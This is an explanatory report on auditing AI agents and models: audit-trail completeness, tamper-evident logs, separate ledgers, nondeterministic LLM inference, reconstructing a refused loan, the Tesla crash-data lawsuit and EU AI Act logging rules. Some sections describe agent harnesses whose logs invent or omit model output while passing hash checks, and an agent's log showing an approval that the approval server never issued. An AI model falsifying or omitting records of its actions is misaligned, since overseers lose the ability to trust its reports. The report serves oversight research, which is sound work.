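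Most of the dimensions have one measure of how much of the evidence exists and another of how good it is. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that matter. The log lists all ten, but it records only the tool and the time for each, when it should also record the arguments and the result. Its coverage of actions is 100%, but its fidelity, the share of necessary fields that an auditor can recover, is 50%. Lifecycle coverage is the share of an action's phases that the log shows. If an email was blocked, retried, approved and then sent, and the log shows only the sending, it covers one phase out of four.

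Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five dimensions, because a log can fail on any one while doing well on the others. They don't formally prove that five are enough. They also don't suggest minimum scores, so a bank would have to set its own.

### Why a missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Suppose the bank requires a person's approval before an agent emails anyone outside the bank. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know who received each email, when the agent sent it, and whether and when a person approved it. The bank's log records the recipient and sending time of a million emails but has no field for approvals, so the auditor can't use it to tell whether the agent followed the rule.

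An agent's log might show that it sent an email to an outside address at 10:02, but not whether a loan officer approved the email at 10:01. The auditor would then have to report that compliance can't be determined from the log, however many entries of the same kind it contains.

Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a log can't settle whether an agent followed a rule if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry. They admit that the result isn't deep. Their proof is very short because they define a rule as decidable only when the log contains every field it requires. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues this more convincingly by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records, as in the example of the email at 10:02.

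An auditor can learn more from a blank field than from a missing one. If the bank's log has a field for approvals, the bank can show that it records every approval there, and the field is blank for this email, the auditor can report a violation. Adding the field before the agent starts work is easy, but nobody can reliably fill it in for a million old emails.

Zhao applies this to a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a period, a version of the policy, or the records that would show whether it is true. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, a person must first approve the recipient and the exact attachment, so the agent can't get approval for one document and send another. The agent, the server that issues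 approvals, and the gateway that delivers the mail keep separate logs.

For one email, all three logs match, so it followed the policy. For a second, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the approval server's log is complete and has no matching approval. That email alone contradicts the claim about March. The third email falls within an hour of the server's log that the firm lost while moving its storage. The auditor can't tell whether that email followed the policy, and would be wrong to report a violation. Confirming the claim takes much more evidence than contradicting it, because the auditor has to show that the logs cover every such email and that each one complied.

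### Evidence from agent software

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for their position, all from tools they developed. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of which it rated critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

This is only indirect evidence about audit trails, since a project could have insecure tools and a good log. Many of the findings may also be false alarms. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned another agent, OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probably false.

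Stronger evidence comes from a program called Aegis, which checks each tool call against the operator's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a tamper-evident record, so people can detect later changes. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were about 23 milliseconds or less. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

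Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had collected and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls. An attacker who knew how it worked might still get through. The experiment also shows that checking and recording every action needn't slow an agent down much.

The third piece of evidence is a method for attributing text when logs are missing. It adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a shared text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed everything identifying the agents, it scored 21.5% to 24.5% on attributing text to agents, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the score is impressive only if the test was harder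 than naming an agent, as the other methods' scores suggest it was.

At best, this method shows who wrote what, not whether anyone approved an action. It works only if the operator set it up before losing the logs.

### Making changes detectable

Suppose the bank's record was complete and correct on the day of the refusal, with 14 on the scanned form and 4 in the model's input. After the applicant complains, an employee who wants to hide the mistake replaces the scan with one that shows 4. The bank can use several layers of protection to make this change detectable.

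The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. This stops ordinary staff, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to get around it.

The next layer uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel of the scan would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

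h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the application, including its scan, is entry 2 in a log of five. If the employee changes it, the stored h₂ will no longer be correct, and neither will h₃, h₄ and h₅, because each depends on the hash before it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 2.

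But the formula doesn't involve a secret, so the employee could recalculate h₂ to h₅ and save the new values. Digital signatures make this harder. The bank signs each entry or batch with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can't sign the altered log, but the bank still can, so signatures don't prevent tampering by the bank itself.

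For that, someone outside the bank needs to hold evidence of what the log contained. The bank could send a regulator every application, but this would be cumbersome and would expose its customers' data. A Merkle tree reduces a whole batch of records to a single hash. A program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. If r₁ to r₄ are the hashes of four records, then

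root = H(H(r₁ ‖ r₂) ‖ H(r₃ ‖ r₄))

To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the bank gives the regulator the record, r₄ and H(r₁ ‖ r₂). The regulator hashes the record, combines that hash with the other two, and checks that the result matches the root, without having to see any of the other applications. The proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a million records.

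Once someone else holds the root, the bank can't change a record in that batch without causing a mismatch. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To compare the layers, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The table shows at how many of the ten they detected each kind of tampering:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
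|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain alone didn't detect changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. It also couldn't reveal whether the owner had shown different versions of the log to different people, since each version was internally consistent. The Merkle results apply only if the attacker doesn't also rebuild the stored tree.

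The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimated that publishing a root after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They see blockchains as most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to hold the roots. A bank and its regulator could agree on a timestamping service, which would probably be cheaper and easier.

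### What these protections cannot detect

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If a bank clerk mistypes a number from a form and the bank throws the form away, the chain preserves the wrong number. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and making the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the record left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 records passed the hash check.

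A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the records showed the gaps.

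The owner of a log can rewrite it before publishing a root. If the bank publishes a root every midnight, it has up to a day to replace the scan, recalculate the hashes and sign the result. The root will then protect the altered version. Publishing more often shortens this period but doesn't remove it. For the same reason, signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it beforehand.

### A record that the agent does not write

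Both Zhao and Dai et al. recommend keeping a second record, outside the control of the agent and its harness, and comparing it with the first. Agents don't usually come with one. Dai et al. used a language model to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company rechecked the verdicts and also found none.

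In the researchers' own design, a separate program keeps a ledger of everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process that starts, and every file that changes on the computer. A second program compares this ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash check.

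In their most careful test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions to the rules. A company would therefore probably have to adjust the rules to its own logs.

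People and AI models that had only the harness's record did much worse. In another set of 115 altered records, panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations. The best of three AI models detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records.

The ledger can also miss a false test result if the harness gives it to the model and logs it too, because the messages between them will match the record. In all 11 runs that Dai and colleagues set up this way, the ledger showed that the result was false, but only because it had separately recorded the code that the test program returned when it failed. The company running the system could also rewrite the ledger undetected, unless someone else has a copy. In this case the model's provider had copies of all 708 calls in the most careful test, and they matched the ledger exactly.

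A bank may already have second records of some events. Its mail gateway logs outgoing emails, and the credit bureau probably logs requests for reports. The scanned form can be used to check what the clerk typed. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's log doesn't show which of these happened, but without it the discrepancy would go unnoticed. The gateway's log is a reliable check only if every outgoing email has to pass through the gateway.

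### Surviving a crash

An accurate record can still be lost if the computer fails. When a program saves data, the operating system often holds it in memory for a while before writing it to the disk. If the bank's system tells an applicant they have been refused, and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the log will have no entry for the decision.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains that no design can avoid this if it answers before saving the record. Beshane built a prototype that can either answer immediately or wait for the computer to confirm that the record is on the disk. With four worker threads on an Apple computer, answering immediately took a median of 0.14 milliseconds and allowed about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting took 16 milliseconds and allowed about 240 requests a second. Either way, the prototype returns a signed receipt stating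 whether the record was safely stored. Someone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the company to produce the matching record.

Waiting would be fast enough for loan applications, since 240 a second is more than 20 million a day, but it could be too slow for a system that checks thousands of card payments a second. The 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured is almost certainly too short to include this kind of wait, so a bank comparing products should ask whether the quoted times include it. The bank also needs a copy elsewhere in case it loses the disk.

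### The conflict with privacy

A log that could prove the typing error would contain the applicant's income, debts and employer, and perhaps her signature. An agent's log might include whole emails and credit reports. The bank has to protect all of this for years, and a second record gives it another copy to protect. In the most careful test by Dai and colleagues, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, although they calculated that 1.08 times would have been enough.

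One solution is to put only hashes in the tamper-evident log and keep the private data in an encrypted store. But an ordinary hash doesn't hide a value well if there are few possibilities. The number of months someone has held a job has perhaps 600 plausible values, so anyone who sees its hash can hash all 600 and look for the match. For short identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. They suggest a store with restricted access for any text that reviewers need to read.

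Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key. This would let a bank show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. In principle, the bank could also erase an applicant's data by destroying the key, which would leave the hash chain intact. But their system calculates each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret, so if the bank deletes only the event's key, anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The researchers don't claim that erasing data this way would satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

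The bank could also record less. Zhao recommends that a second record hold only the fields needed to check a particular claim. But the bank may not know in advance what people will want to check. If it leaves out dates of birth to protect applicants, an examiner can't use the log to test whether the model treats younger people unfairly. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit trails can conflict with data protection rules, but don't offer a solution.

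### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards cover logging for AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies to AI systems in general. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging under the EU's AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national standards bodies began voting on in November 2025, describes a typical log entry as containing a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity rating. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of bias and human intervention. Organisations must choose which events to log based on risk and explain their choice in the technical documentation. They must also document how accurate the timestamps are and what happens if the log runs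 out of space.

The draft's general requirements are much less specific about protection. They require organisations to identify what they need to keep logs accurate and confidential, but seem to leave the choice of method open, for example between append-only storage and published hashes. The logging software can be part of the AI system or separate from it, so a system that writes the only record of its own actions might comply. Zhao would like guidance to go further and have each organisation name a second source of records for every important kind of action.

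CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, requires that if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A bank might treat a refused car loan as reversible, but a wrongly refused mortgage could mean that someone loses a particular house. The draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries, not that they are accurate or complete.

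Both standards were close to completion in late 2026. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage on 28 August. The project page of the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft, so the international text has either just been published or soon will be. CEN sent prEN 18229-1 to its members for comment on 28 May, and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. A standards catalogue gives its publication date as 30 May 2027.

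## Reproducing a past decision

When the regulator asks about the refused loan eight months later, the bank could try to reproduce the decision in three ways. It could rerun, or replay, the decision by putting the same data through the same version of the model and checking whether the score is 23% again. It could reconstruct the decision, using its records to work out what happened on 3 March without running anything. Or, if it has lost the model, it could retrain one on the same old loans and check whether it behaves like the original.

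A company can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A bank that deleted the model can still reconstruct the refusal if it kept good records. Another bank might keep the model and the forty input values but have no record of who approved the 20% limit. It could then rerun the case exactly without knowing who was responsible.

### What an exact rerun needs

A rerun of the scoring model is usually easy, provided the bank kept everything that affected the output. A language model adds a few more items to the list:

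| What the bank has to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers set in training | The bank runs version 3.3 instead of 3.2 |
| Code and libraries | A newer library treats blank fields differently |
| Preprocessing, the code that turns raw data into inputs | The code calculates the applicant's age from today's date, so she is a year older |
| Retrieved documents | The bank fetches a new credit report instead of using the one from 2 March |
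| Prompts, including standing instructions | Staff have reworded the instructions since March |
| Random seed and sampling settings | The language model picks different words |
| Hardware | A different chip adds numbers in a different order |

Preprocessing is easy to overlook because the model's version number may not cover it. Suppose the code fills in a blank income field with the average income of recent applicants. It might enter $52,000 in March and $55,000 in November, even though the model hasn't changed.

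A rerun also tests the records. If the bank puts the stored values into version 3.2 and gets 19%, something in the record is wrong or missing. A matching score of 23% is weaker evidence that the record is correct, because another version might happen to give the same score. If a few hundred decisions from the same day also matched, a coincidence would be much less likely.

The bank also needs to know where each item came from, which engineers call its lineage. For version 3.2, the lineage would link the weights to a particular training run, the code for that run, and a dated copy of the old loans. If the bank discovers that staff at one branch have been mistyping job lengths for two years, good lineage records let it find every model trained on that branch's loans and every applicant those models scored.

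### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In double precision, a common format that keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Similarly, a computer that kept only three significant digits would compute (1,230 + 4) + 4 as 1,230, because it would round 1,234 to 1,230 after each addition. It would compute 1,230 + (4 + 4) as 1,240, because it would round 1,238 to 1,240.

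Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models are mostly not the reason the order changes. Many engineers thought they were, because GPU cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. But the calculations that a language model uses to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first, and a GPU that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

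The main cause is how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum. Suppose it has to add four numbers. When the batch is small, one core might add the first two while another adds the last two, and the software then combines the results. When the batch is large, each core has plenty of other work, so a single core might add all four in turn. The two methods can give answers that differ in the last digit, so the refused applicant's memo could depend on how many other people were using the server at 10:14 that morning.

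A change in the last digit of a token's probability usually doesn't matter, because the most likely token is far enough ahead. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can swap their order, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab measured this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

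The difference might not matter to a reader here, because both of those answers are right, but it would matter in a loan memo where "approve" and "refuse" were nearly tied. Models that reason at length before answering are also more vulnerable to this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and affect its accuracy. Changing the number or type of GPUs had similar effects to changing the batch size.

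### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

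Other developers soon built similar modes into vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, but speed remained a problem. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slower calculations, which cut output by 56% in one test. It suggests this may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification instead of for serving customers.

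*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which keeps the batch the same size instead of changing how the software adds. The system reads each prompt on its own, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests while the model writes. One step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with this method. The guarantee holds only if the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stay the same, so a bank that replaced its GPUs between March and November could still get a different memo.

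Switching on a deterministic mode doesn't always make a model deterministic, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They varied the batch, how the software split up a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the scores matched in every comparison under three of the four configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, all four configurations produced mismatches in every type of test. For example, under one configuration of vLLM's deterministic mode, the scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the software split the prompt differently.

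A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, and the deterministic modes usually reduced the number of mismatches. Still, a bank should test the exact model and settings it uses. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used computer-checked proofs to show that it should keep matching under stated assumptions. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

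The bank has to pay for any of this before it knows which decisions people will dispute. If it used ordinary software in March and switches to a deterministic mode in November, its reruns will match one another but not necessarily the original memo. It can still run the case many times in November. If the model recommends refusal in 998 of 1,000 runs, rounding probably didn't decide the outcome. If it recommends refusal in only 540, the applicant has a good reason to ask for a person to review her case.

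### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Like the scoring model, a language model can give repeatable results and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a system could meet their definition of determinism while producing the wrong scores every time.

Making a model repeatable can hide how fragile its recommendation is. Suppose "approve" and "refuse" are so close that the ordinary software recommends refusal about half the time. A deterministic mode might recommend it every time. The bank's decision would look more solid, but the grounds for it would be no better. To test the recommendation, the bank could make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the documents, and see whether the answer changes.

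Repeatability does make errors easier to find. With a deterministic system, the bank can test the effect of changing 4 to 14 with one pair of runs instead of many.

### Retraining an equivalent model

Retraining the model requires more than rerunning it, because each step of training can affect the next. The bank would need the original loan records, unchanged, the order in which the training program read them, and the same random seeds, code and hardware. If the bank had since deleted even a few customers' records, retraining could produce a slightly different model.

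Exact repetition seems possible in at least some cases. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs of an eight-billion-parameter model produced identical training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores, so small differences in its answers would normally affect its later training. Both runs used the same setup throughout, which is easier than rebuilding one from the previous year.

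Most people who retrain a model will accept a less exact match, such as equal accuracy. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to check whether the bank's account of its training is plausible, or whether a model that left out how long applicants had been in their jobs would have predicted repayment just as well. It isn't enough for the applicant, because two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about her. If the retrained model puts her risk at 19%, that doesn't show that the original made a mistake.

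### When a rerun is impossible

Even with good engineering, the bank may be unable to reproduce a decision if it rents a language model over the internet, because the provider holds the weights and may update or withdraw the model. A fixed version name helps while the provider still offers that version, but the bank can't see whether the provider has changed the hardware or surrounding software. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which repeated runs produced task scores up to 70% apart, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

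Live data can also prevent the bank from reproducing a decision. The credit bureau's file on the applicant will have changed by November, so a rerun that fetches a new report will use different data from the original. The bank can solve this by storing the report it used, if its contract with the bureau and privacy law allow that.

An agent's decisions are even harder to reproduce because its actions affect the outside world. If the loan agent emailed the applicant's employer in March, rerunning it would send another email. Engineers can avoid this by feeding the agent recorded replies instead of letting it contact anyone. But the recordings cover only what the agent did the first time. If it asks for a bank statement that it didn't ask for in March, the engineers have no recorded reply to give it, and the rest of the run no longer reproduces the original decision.

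### Reconstructing the decision from records

When a rerun is impossible, the bank has to rely on what it wrote down. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, sets out six groups of fields to store for every decision. Applied to the refused loan, they would answer these questions:

| Group of fields | Question about the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Decision context | What information did the bank have at the time? |
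| Decision logic | Which model and rules turned that information into a refusal? |
| Decision boundary | Which limit applied, and which other systems supplied data or acted on the result? |
| Decision quality indicators | Was there any sign that the score was unreliable? |
| Human override record | Did a person use their own judgement to change the result? |
| Temporal metadata | When did each step happen, and is the sequence intact? |

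Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to review any score within five points of the limit. The applicant's 23% falls within that range, but nobody reviewed it. Rerunning the model would produce 23% again without revealing that the bank had broken its own rule. The override record would reveal this, as long as the bank had also kept the policy that applied in March.

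Complete records can still hold wrong data, like the mistyped 4, and some of these errors give nobody a reason to check. In Solozobov's example, a fraud detector working from out-of-date information gives a transaction a risk score of 0.62 instead of 0.85, which puts it below the threshold for review. Nobody opens a case, and the log entry looks just like one for a legitimate payment.

Solozobov also rated how many of the six groups different kinds of system fill without extra logging. Systems of fixed rules fill five. A trained model combined with fixed rules, like the bank's score and its 20% limit, fills three. A trained model whose results a person reviews fills one, and agents that delegate work to one another fill none. These ratings are one researcher's judgements about types of system, not measurements of real ones, and the zero doesn't apply to a single agent with a few fixed tools.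 Still, the ratings suggest that a bank could make its decisions easier to reconstruct by keeping the final step as a written rule instead of leaving it to a model.

### Why evidence from agents is scattered

A conventional loan decision happens at one point, when the lender compares the applicant's score with a cutoff. When several AI agents handle a loan, there may be no such point. One might take the application and divide up the work, a second might fetch the credit report, a third might assess the applicant's income, and the first might then combine their answers into a refusal.

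Solozobov calls the result "evidence fragmentation". Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often with no shared number linking entries about the same decision. If two applicants named Maria Lopez apply within a minute of each other, and the second agent's log contains only "credit report, M. Lopez, 10:14", an investigator may not be able to tell whose report it was. The logs also tend to record what an agent did but not why it had permission. That information may exist only in the instructions that one agent passed to another, which the software discards when the task ends.

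Solozobov's remedy is to give every delegated task an identifier that links it to the task it came from, and to record what the agent was asked to do, what limits it had and which of them it checked. The proposal is untested and depends on every agent cooperating, and a bank can't force an outside provider's agent to produce such records. Even a cooperative agent may give a reason that had no effect on what it did. Solozobov therefore wants the records tied to checks by ordinary software, such as a mail server that won't send a message without a valid approval.

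### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal car crash shows how much can depend on finding the record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

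After the crash, the car's computer packaged its data into a "snapshot" and sent it to Tesla. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the snapshot was on Tesla's servers when Angulo and the Benavides family asked for it, but Tesla did not find it. The company searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

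The families' lawyers found this out only because the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, which held a second copy. In 2024 the lawyers hired a hacker to examine the contents of one computer. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes he found the snapshot, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the copy in its central database. The families accused Tesla of hiding the data, and Tesla said it had been clumsy. The judge did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the families had spent on recovering the data.

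The snapshot settled some of the facts, but the two sides disagreed about what they proved. A video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, then planning a path straight through them. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the families' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

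No record could have settled their disagreement, which was about what the car ought to have done. The jury had to decide that, and in August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. The missing data may have hurt Tesla more by being missing than by what it showed. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over access to the data had probably affected the verdict significantly.

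Recorded data can settle a narrower question much faster. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. Less than four weeks later, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), confirmed that he had engaged the software but found that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The pedal data show that the driver, not the software, was controlling the speed. They don't show why he pressed the pedal, and the NTSB had yet to determine the probable cause.

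## What laws require

In the Florida lawsuit, the families recovered Tesla's crash data only because a second copy had survived in the car. Lawmakers want companies to keep such data before anyone knows who will need it, and to explain their systems' decisions to the people affected. What a borrower can demand after being refused a loan depends on where she lives.

In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which places its heavier duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

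### What the EU AI Act asks for

*Article 12* (AI Act Service Desk) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 does list the data required for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a loan model has to write its own list, and might leave out the approval of the 20% limit.

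Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a firm whose model has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe.

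The Act doesn't name an explanation method or say how faithful an explanation must be. Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, but it sets no minimum. Leaving methods out of the law makes sense, because a law that prescribed guided backpropagation in 2015 would have required a method that later failed sanity checks. But it means the bank must decide for itself whether a SHAP chart is good enough.

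Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with stronger measures for more autonomous systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Adding an explanation to the screen may not meet this requirement, since heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model in the Michigan trial. The Act doesn't specify what share of bad outputs an overseer must catch.

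Deployers have duties of their own under Article 26 (AI Act Service Desk). The bank must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people with the necessary authority to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

Providers and deployers must both keep logs. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A bank that deleted its logs of the 3 March refusal after six months would have lost them in early September, two months before the regulator asked for them. Six months would be hard to defend as suitable for a loan that takes years to repay. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

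*Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide them, even if a software firm built the model. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions a person made based on the system's output.

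The bank could reply that its model put her risk at 23%, that its limit is 20%, and that nobody reviewed the case. Article 86 doesn't make clear whether the "main elements" also include the factors behind the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The bank's reply would fail that standard because it gives her nothing to check.

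### When the duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and a year later for systems built into products such as toys and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

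Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. The European logging standard is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027. Even if it is published on time, providers will have only about six months to apply it to stand-alone systems.

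The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the bank is still using version 3.2 in December 2027, it could keep using it without taking on the new duties. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining the same design on newer loans counts as a significant change. A bank that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one were more accurate or easier to explain.

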